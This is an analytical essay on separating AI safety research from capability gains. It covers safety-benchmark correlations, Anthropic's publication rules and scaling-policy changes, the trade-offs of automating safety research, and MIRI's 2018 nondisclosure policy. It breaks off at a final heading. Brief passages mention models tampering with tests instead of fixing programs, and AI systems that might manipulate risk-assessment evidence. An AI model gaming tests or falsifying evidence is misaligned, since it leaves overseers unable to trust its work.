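In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept 48 for most of the analysis. They compared benchmarks with one another instead of building a single capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, meaning more capable models tended to score worse. The main findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

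This partly confirms the 2024 results, though bias looks more closely tied to capability than it did there. One reason is that BBQ, the best-known bias benchmark, can produce several scores. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score therefore correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found a similar split, with a capability correlation of 0.77 for BBQ questions whose answers are in the text and −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

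Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark was scored often explained its correlations better than what it tested. Benchmarks scored by a language model tended to correlate with one another. Some of the low correlations in the 2024 study may therefore come from comparing tests that were scored differently, although MT-Bench is also scored by a language model and still reached a correlation of 0.79.

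### What a correlation can't show about a method

One reader of *Safetywashing*'s summary post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety could rise together for that reason alone. The reader added that anyone could lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

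The invented models show how this can happen. Suppose Oak's developer trains it to resist jailbreaks and its score rises from 55 to 95. The squared rank differences now add up to 6, and the correlation rises from −0.1 to 0.7, even though the other four models haven't changed and Oak's improvement came from the jailbreak training rather than from greater capability. Changing one model would affect the correlation much less in a set of 26, but several developers often adopt the same safety technique at about the same time.

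Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this kind of instability in real data from tests for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Across the first nine models they studied, the share of harmless records labelled correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. A score that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU across the same 20 models. A researcher could therefore have made R-Judge look like a capability test, or not, by choosing which models and score to use.

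In the discussion below the post, one *Safetywashing* author accepted much of the objection. The author wrote that the correlations depend on the models and benchmarks chosen and don't show that capability causes safety. *Safetywashing* didn't claim that the correlations would hold for stronger models or new safety techniques. They were meant as a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow. The author also thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, which would remove some of the problem.

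That defence works for choosing research topics, but it is less useful to a group worried that its own work will advance capabilities, which needs to know what its method does to a model. A method can raise a model's score on a benchmark that tracks capability without making the model more capable. For example, the Brier score tracks accuracy across different models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. To check, a team can train the same model with and without its method and run capability tests on both, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika advised in 2022.

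Ren and colleagues don't want the field to rely on such comparisons, because researchers tend to abandon them. Early studies of how well image models handle blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but researchers gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that are hard to misuse, but a careful team can still make the comparison for its own method.

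### Properties that track capability and still matter

A model that controls medical equipment needs to be accurate, even though capabilities researchers already work on accuracy. Ren and colleagues would agree that accuracy matters, but they argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, safety researchers can leave it to others and work on problems that growth won't solve. They also said that a benchmark highly correlated with general capabilities may fail to measure the intended safety property.

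Their reply is reasonable if the property improves far enough and soon enough. A correlation of 0.9 shows only how the models rank. The ranking would be the same if every model scored 30 points lower, and even the best model may fail too often to be used in a hospital. A group that drops a problem because of its correlation is also assuming that the trend will continue, which the authors don't promise. They noted that TruthfulQA had tracked capability less closely in weaker models.

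A high correlation with capability can be a sign of success. According to the summary post, ideal training techniques would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that stronger models become safer by default. If researchers found such a technique for honesty and every developer used it, honesty benchmarks would start to correlate with capability. A reviewer who looked only at the correlation might dismiss the research that produced it.

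A model can also look safer than it is because it lacks capability. AgentHarm, one of the tests in Wang and colleagues' study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a safety test may rightly rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2, an early language model, because GPT-5 might be able to help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't.

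### Spillover that benchmarks miss

Neither the two measurements nor the capabilities correlation can detect whether an idea will later help other researchers improve capabilities. In the worksheet's example, adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate, so it would easily have passed a test for capability gains. But in answer to the question about possible harm, Hendrycks and Mazeika recorded that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, which no test of the original classifiers would have revealed. They considered this a one-off with little room for further gains.

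The gap is widest for research aimed at understanding models. *Safetywashing* left out transparency, the study of how models work inside, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Publishing a finding about how models work doesn't immediately change any model's score, even if engineers later build on it. Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, but they weren't trying to measure leaks and didn't address this problem.

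### Prizes and everyday use

In 2022, the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop offered $50,000 for papers that explained well how their work related to existential risk (announcement, *neurips ml safety workshop 2022*). Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risk. This requirement is more like the worksheet's written questions than its measurements.

The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and several of his co-authors on *Safetywashing* worked, later ran SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks, and asked entrants to separate safety clearly from capability. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that SafeBench attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded $250,000 to eight of them. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score. They could consider a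 benchmark's correlation with capabilities as part of the first criterion, but it was not a separate criterion.

AI companies seem to have been slower to change. In 2024, Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had included those questions only for comparison. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies reported when releasing a new model.

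## Rules against working on certain techniques

No benchmark can show whether other people will later build on an idea, so a group may prefer to refuse in advance to work on a whole technique, even when a particular project looks harmless. This leaves much less guesswork, and the people keenest on a project no longer decide whether it is safe enough. But the group also gives up projects that would have done no harm.

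An organization that adopts a rule against a technique has to decide exactly what the rule covers. Its members could avoid the technique altogether, use it without publishing anything about it, or publish a paper without releasing the model.

### Four things a group might refuse

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names training data, computation and improved algorithms as the three main ingredients of better AI performance. Most techniques that a safety organization might refuse to work on add to one of these. Others concern the software that people build around a finished model.

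Faster training methods, which Conjecture treated as infohazards, are an obvious candidate for such a rule because anyone who trains a model can use them. Anthropic's founders noticed in the mid-2010s that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. At that rate it doubles about every three and a half months, so a method that halves the computation needed for a given result is equivalent to about three and a half months of growth. A group that refuses to look for such methods can run fewer experiments with the same amount of computation. If it wants to train the same model with and without a safeguard, at several sizes, it has to use the full amount of computation for each run or wait for someone else to publish a more efficient method.

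Larger training runs can advance capabilities without any new idea. Members of Anthropic's founding team had worked on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computation and data. A record-breaking run therefore produces a more capable model and shows competitors what they could get for the same money. But Anthropic argued that many serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which two models argue and a judge decides between them. A group could compromise by training no model larger than the largest one already available to the public. It could then study most problems a little late, but it couldn't warn anyone about a danger before another developer had built a model that posed it.

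These two entries belong together because a group that keeps its computing budget fixed but learns to train twice as efficiently gets roughly the model that a run twice the size would have given it.

Agent software lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. It can quickly make existing models more useful, including models with no safeguards, and copying it costs almost nothing. Yet people who test models for dangerous abilities need good agent software too. A tester with poor software may conclude that a model can't carry out a cyberattack when a better-equipped criminal could get it to do so. In an October 2024 compliance review that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that the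 tests had badly underestimated its models. A testing group can avoid most of the risk of improving other people's models by building strong software and keeping it private, though that only works if few people need it.

Reinforcement learning environments are sets of automatically scored tasks that a model practises on. For example, a model might be asked to fix a faulty program and get a reward if the program then passes its tests. Any developer can use a good environment to make a model better at the kind of work it covers. Coding environments are a particular worry because a model that programs well can help to build its successor. But researchers also need environments to study how training goes wrong, such as when a model learns to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. They can do some of this research in small, deliberately flawed environments that teach few useful skills,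 but it is less clear whether the results carry over to the environments that companies use.

Each entry on the list needs exceptions, and applying them requires some of the judgement that the list was meant to replace. For example, a ban on new agent software is easy to follow, but if it has an exception for testing, someone has to decide whether an improvement is really for testing.

### Anthropic's rule about publishing

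In a 2023 essay, Anthropic divided its research into three kinds, one of which was capabilities research. This work aims to make AI better at any sort of task, for example through more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic did this research because its safety researchers needed strong models to study. It generally didn't publish the work, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. The rule therefore restricted publication, and staff still worked on at least two areas, efficiency and reinforcement learning, that a stricter group would have refused.

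The other two kinds were about alignment. "Alignment science" tests whether models are really aligned and tries to understand them. "Alignment capabilities" develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Anthropic acknowledged that these methods are often commercially valuable but maintained that they are safety research. It argued that later safety methods depend on them, that they make models better assistants for alignment research, and that developers will invest more in safety if it also makes their models more useful.

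The categories sort research by its purpose, which is a poor guide to who will use it. Anthropic's own essay, for example, lists Constitutional AI under alignment but elsewhere describes it as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduces the need for human feedback.

Anthropic keeps some of its training methods private. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows it to remove sensitive details about them from its public risk reports. The stated reasons include public safety and protecting intellectual property, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic withholds for safety and how much for business reasons.

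Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deploying Claude after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Anthropic showed real restraint, and probably lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot as a result. But a limit based on what others have released loosens whenever they release something better. A company that follows such a limit avoids pushing the public frontier forward, though it can still build the strongest model in the world in private. Its customers and competitors may also come to expect each release to match the best model available.

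### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set new industry benchmarks. Some people in AI safety were dismayed because they believed the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The argument that followed was about both the model and what Anthropic's leaders had told people in private.

The best-known account came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic. A participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum discussion of the release, wrote that according to Moskovitz, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to him that Anthropic wouldn't "meaningfully advance the frontier". The participant also wrote that senior staff had given people in AI safety the impression that the company would stay at or behind the frontier, but nobody could quote them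 saying so.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, recalled understanding from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for somebody else to move first. A year before the dispute, a commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion of the 2023 essay, had reported hearing from an unnamed employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not right at the front, where it would make the race worse. The commenter found this plausible but was puzzled that Claude seemed to have been ahead of the public competition.

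Others remembered a looser strategy. One participant in the 2024 argument had understood that Anthropic would think carefully about the timing of releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, which is weaker than a promise never to lead. People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Its defenders pointed out that, apart from one test of graduate-level science, it did little better than GPT-4, and did worse than a later version of that model. If so, Anthropic could have kept even the promise that Moskovitz described, which was only not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier.

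The written record contains no promise by Anthropic not to release the best model in the world. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it would "aim to be thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but neither statement rules out such a release.

| What Anthropic said or reportedly said | Evidence | What happened |
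|---|---|---|
| It generally doesn't publish capabilities research | Written, 2023 | It still withholds some details of its training methods |
| It held back the first Claude in 2022 | Written afterwards, 2023 | It released Claude once the gap to public models had narrowed |
| It wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier | Moskovitz's account of a private conversation | It now releases frontier models |
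| It would stay near the front but not lead | A commenter's account of what an employee said | It now releases frontier models |
| It would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Written policy, 2023 | It dropped the pledge in February 2026 |

The private accounts are similar enough that Amodei or his colleagues probably did say things that sounded like a promise of restraint. The accounts don't establish the exact wording, which matters because a promise about which models to release is compatible with telling investors that the company hopes to build the best one. Several people relied on what they thought they had heard, but they had no text to hold the company to. If Anthropic had written the rule down, it would have needed to define the frontier, say whether unreleased models counted, and announce any change.

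### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a different commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked each level of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

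This rule limited the danger from Anthropic's own models, but it did not forbid advancing capabilities or address how much those models spurred on other developers. A company with excellent safeguards could have followed it while releasing the world's most powerful model every month. Still, it was the closest thing Anthropic had to a written rule that might one day have made it stop advancing capabilities.

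Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The announcement cited a RAND report that described protecting models from the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

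The policy also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped the pledge in anticipation of this problem, which it conceded had not yet arisen.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may go ahead once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own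 are at least as good.

The two commitments don't cover the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the first commitment will seldom apply. The second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In November, the company used its freedom to pause, delaying the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the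 delay and that it could last longer if safety work fell behind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

A six-week delay slows capabilities more directly than most publication rules do. But Anthropic chose to delay once and has not pledged to do so again.

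### The argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic has given two main reasons for building frontier models. The older, scientific reason, from its 2023 essay, is that safety researchers need to study the systems that cause concern and see how safety methods change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. The essay adds that an organization has to know how to get new safety research into real systems quickly.

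The newer reason is to influence other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure makes others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He says a leading company has more influence over the others, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing.

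There is some evidence for this influence besides Amodei's recollections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, and governments later began to require such documents. But if competitors copied Anthropic's stronger policy, they may also copy the weaker one.

Critics reply that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If even the best safety practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He also notes that Amodei concedes in his essay that the strategy works to some extent from second place, and he seems to be right about that. The scientific argument has the same weakness, since it shows that researchers need access to very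 capable models but not that their employer must be the first to build or sell them.

In November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a harsher criticism, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, claims that Anthropic, by concentrating on coding, has pushed AI self-improvement more aggressively than any other company, but it gives little basis for the comparison. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that the statement's signatories included supporters of faster AI progress as well as people who want to slow it down, and that one had co-founded xAI, a competitor.

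One remaining possible limit is Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In a 2023 essay, the company went further, writing that it should act as though this might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. A rule that depends on a belief needs some account of what would change that belief, and Anthropic warned in the same essay that the most dangerous scenarios might look safe until very powerful systems existed.

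### Tools that automate safety research

AI systems that do safety research are the hardest case for any list of refused techniques. Suppose a group builds an agent to find training methods that stop a model from lying. The agent proposes a method, writes the code, trains a small model, scores the result and tries again. If someone replaces the honesty score with a mathematics score, the same agent looks for ways to make models better at mathematics. A strict list would have ruled out the project from the start, because the group had to build agent software and may have needed reinforcement learning environments to teach the agent how to do research.

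But refusing to automate safety research may also be dangerous. If companies automate capabilities research while safety researchers work by hand, the gap between safety and capability will widen. The choice depends on how much automation speeds up each kind of research.

Suppose researchers produce *s* units of safety and *c* units of capability each year, and AI becomes dangerous after *K* units of capability. They have *K*/*c* years, in which they do *sK*/*c* units of safety work. Now a tool makes safety research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *b* times as fast. The time shrinks to *K*/(*bc*), and the safety work done in it becomes

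(*a*/*b*) × (*sK*/*c*)

so the tool helps only if *a* is larger than *b*.

Some useful work can't be automated, such as passing laws or earning the trust of other governments. If people do *h* units of this slow work each year, the total improves only when

*a* > *b* + (*b* − 1) × *h*/*s*

The table uses invented numbers, with *K* = 30, *c* = 10, and *s* and *h* both equal to 1.

| Effect of the tool | Years left | Safety research | Slow work | Total |
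|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety 3 times as fast, capabilities 1.5 times | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Both 3 times as fast | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety twice as fast, capabilities 4 times | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

A tool that helps safety research and capabilities research equally still does harm, because it uses up time that people needed for other things.

One of these numbers, *b*, can be roughly estimated for Anthropic. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. If AI accounted for all of it, *b* would be about 2, and under the table's other assumptions safety research would have to become more than three times as fast to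 compensate. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and there is no similar estimate for safety research.

There are reasons to expect *a* to be the smaller number. An agent can try thousands of ideas if a computer can score them, and a computer can score a maths test more reliably than it can tell whether a model is honest or only appears to be. The agent may also be untrustworthy. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments while being able to manipulate the evidence. People would then have to spend time checking the work very carefully, which an engineer trying to raise a benchmark score doesn't need to do.

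The answer also depends on who builds the tool. A small safety group that uses a commercial agent adds almost nothing to *b*, because capabilities researchers already have the same agent. If the group invents a much better agent and publishes it, it may add a lot. A sensible rule for such a group would let members automate their own experiments with existing tools but require them to keep general improvements to those tools private. Other safety groups would lose some help, but the group could still automate its work while avoiding the largest addition to *b*.

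That rule doesn't help Anthropic, which makes the tools. Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that Anthropic told investors of a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next. When Anthropic improves a model for safety research, the people who train the model's successor can use it too.

Anthropic has responded with limits on timing and with disclosure. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If a company trained a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 8%, and a 90-day wait by about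 half. The wait would help most if safety researchers could use the new model before capabilities researchers did.

Anthropic's policy also requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and the company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of research. Outsiders may learn more from these measures about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, but the measures don't require Anthropic to stop at a particular speed.

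The policy does contain a threshold for automated research, the same doubling of progress that defines a "highly capable" model. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, because METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, while the policy uses the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In February, before rewriting the policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an older threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

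## Keeping results internal by default: MIRI's policy from 2018

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to go ahead with research that might prove dangerous and to keep most of the results to itself. This way, it could still learn from the work, unlike a group that refuses to work on a technique at all.

MIRI is a nonprofit that tries to prevent superhuman AI from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years he realised that such an AI might not share human values, and the institute began to work on that problem instead. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on the mathematics underlying that problem.

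One result was logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI's *Research* explains it with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Roughly, the prices are reasonable if no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

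MIRI was cautious about releasing research even before it adopted this policy. In the announcement, MIRI (2018) quotes a board member, Anna Salamon, who recalls that the institute tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it, although the work involved no practical engineering.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders grew more worried that superhuman AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started a second research programme that relied more on software. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments meant to reduce the network's errors. The result often works well, but people can't easily tell how. MIRI hoped to find a different method that would apply just as widely and produce systems people could understand from the start.

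Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but by twenty he had learned the mathematical concepts that cleared this up. He thought people were still confused in this way about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal.

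### How the rule worked

Axios reported that MIRI posted its new policy on Thanksgiving. From then on, most of its research would be *nondisclosed-by-default*, meaning that results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them. MIRI expected to base such decisions on a specific safety benefit. This was far from normal practice in AI, where researchers routinely post papers online for free before review.

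MIRI's policy requires researchers to make the case for sharing an idea they think is worth sharing, rather than for withholding one they think is dangerous, as is usual. This matters most for ideas that nobody feels strongly about, which stay internal under the policy because no one argues for sharing them.

The rule also let researchers have an idea, discuss it within MIRI and consider its risks only if someone wanted to release it. Previously they had worried about the risks before telling even their colleagues. MIRI also held closed retreats and set up closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with the active support of everyone involved.

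MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups, or with groups that took security seriously and were committed to the common good. It also expected its important findings to come out eventually, since they could not make AI safer unless the people building AI knew about them.

Some researchers negotiated exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, where he had worked with Christiano, and the institute agreed that his research would remain public by default. Hubinger wanted to collaborate with researchers elsewhere, which required sharing his work. He still planned to check each result for possible harm, but he would publish it unless he thought it posed a meaningful risk.

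MIRI therefore never stopped publishing entirely. Most of its work outside the 2017 programme was also nondisclosed by default, according to MIRI (2020), but its researchers still published a good deal in 2020. Hubinger wrote a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

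At least one supporter read the policy more loosely than its wording suggests. In this supporter's view, researchers could publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought the work should obviously be public, and the default was there to protect people who felt uneasy. Exceptions like Hubinger's would then have been fairly ordinary, and the policy's effect would have depended heavily on how easily researchers became uneasy.

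### Researchers who censor themselves

MIRI's most unusual reason for the policy was psychological. Its researchers knew an idea about alignment might help someone build more capable AI five or ten years later. Many of them, including Soares, noticed that they flinched away from new ideas unless they had already thought at length about where those ideas might lead. MIRI feared they were avoiding any idea that was only probably safe, which might include most of the deep insights it was looking for.

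As evidence, MIRI reported that researchers said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. MIRI gave no figures and didn't compare closed retreats with open ones.

Two years later, MIRI gave a reason to doubt part of this evidence, though it did not connect that reason to the policy. It observed that small research retreats often led to unusually productive conversations, and presumed that much of their energy came from novelty and a fixed end date. Staff who had spent the pandemic living and working together in the countryside also felt that their research had sped up. The closed retreats may therefore have helped partly because they were retreats, though this explanation works less well for the closed rooms.

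The psychological argument requires only that researchers fear their ideas might be dangerous. MIRI said it had benefited from postponing the question even when the fears later turned out to be silly. But if the fears are mostly silly, a group could also remove the mental block by persuading its researchers to worry less, without keeping anything from other people.

Free discussion doesn't require long-term secrecy either. A group could keep its discussions private for a week and decide soon afterwards what to publish. But MIRI thought private discussions worked partly because people were promised long-term secrecy, without which they would keep imagining how their ideas would look to others. Nobody seems to have tested whether a week is long enough.

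### Time saved by not explaining

MIRI was in a hurry and wanted its researchers to spend their time developing new ideas rather than presenting old ones. It pointed out that scientists in the early stages of a field have often worked alone or far from their colleagues, and that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret. It considered the extra focus a minor benefit compared with the freedom to think.

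Whether privacy saves time depends on how much outsiders would have helped. Suppose writing for outsiders takes up a fifth of a team's time. A private team can then do in four years what would take an open team five. But if outside criticism lets the open team skip a fifth of the work, by showing that it leads nowhere, both teams finish in four years. If the open team can skip more than a fifth, it finishes first.

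Critics may save less than a fifth of the work on a project that is going well, but they might save most of the work on one that ought to end early. MIRI called the 2017 programme "blue sky" research, so it had good reason to think critics might be valuable. But few outsiders understood its aims, and Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

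Soares's own description of logical induction also suggests that time spent explaining an idea isn't entirely wasted. He wrote that the researchers became less confused as they wrote the paper. A team that doesn't write for outsiders can still write for itself, but it may more easily leave a gap in an argument when every reader already agrees with it.

The comparison with startups is also imperfect, because a startup that works in secret eventually launches its product and soon learns whether customers want it. Basic research has no customers, so researchers who stop showing their work to peers lose the main outside check on it.

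### Who could use a half-finished idea

MIRI also thought that most people had little use for its early work. AI researchers, for example, were not using its work on logical induction. MIRI compared its early work to the notes of Michael Faraday, who recorded his many discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of observations and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations, and MIRI thought that AI researchers could likewise wait until its ideas were clearer.

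This is true of most scientists but not of Maxwell, who found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his work internal until somebody made sense of it, Maxwell, the person best able to do so, could not have read it. MIRI's answer was to invite people who shared its interests to get in touch or apply for a job. That works for people who already know they are interested, but not for someone who might have become interested by reading the research.

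This reason also conflicts somewhat with the fear of speeding up capabilities. If an idea is too rough for AI researchers to use, capabilities researchers can't use it either, and publishing it should do little harm. The two reasons are compatible only if other people later improve the idea and make it more useful. MIRI thought this could happen, so it expected that some results might have to stay private for a very long time.

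### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI's main safety argument was that nobody can tell in advance what a deep insight will make possible. MIRI gave two examples from mathematics to show how differently a successful theory of alignment might turn out.

The first was interval arithmetic. Computers usually store a number as a single approximate value, and small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead, and every operation returns new bounds. If a number lies between 2 and 3, for example, its square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74. To multiply a number between *a* and *b* by a number between *c* and *d*, the computer can work out

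*ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*

and keep the smallest and the largest. This takes four multiplications instead of one. Interval arithmetic shows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make anything faster, so an engineer who wants to train a bigger network has no use for it. If MIRI's theory turned out to be like this, it would make safe AI possible without making unsafe AI easier, and MIRI would want everyone to have it.

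The second example was probability theory. Knowing probability theory is not enough to write a program that recognises cats, and an engineer can write one without thinking much about probability. But the people who developed machine learning relied on it, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. If MIRI's theory turned out to be like this, it might inspire new kinds of capabilities research, and MIRI was much less sure that sharing it widely would do good.

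Screening could easily have missed the second case. Before anyone had built a learning machine, a reviewer would probably have called probability theory harmless.

MIRI didn't claim to know which example its research resembled. It wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost, which supports the comparison with interval arithmetic. But it wanted a foundation for optimization that would apply as broadly as gradient descent. Once other people had such a method, they could try to make it faster and cheaper, whatever MIRI had wanted it for. The comparison with probability theory therefore seems at least as good.

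MIRI accepted that the danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, because a new theory would have little time to change how anyone built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive, and Soares wasn't willing to choose a policy that was safe only if it would arrive soon.

That was reasonable in 2018. But by 2023, the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led some people at MIRI to think that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build an AI capable of destroying the world. If they were right, publishing a new theory of optimization would have been less dangerous than MIRI had thought, because developers didn't need it to build such an AI.

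Delaying publication also helps only if MIRI learns more about the result in the meantime. MIRI expected to understand its results better over time, but admitted that delay gives others less time to build on a result and more time to discover it independently. Suppose human-level AI is 20 years away and MIRI needs 10 years to be confident that a result is harmless. If the result is harmless, other safety researchers have lost half the time they had to use it.

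### How the research turned out

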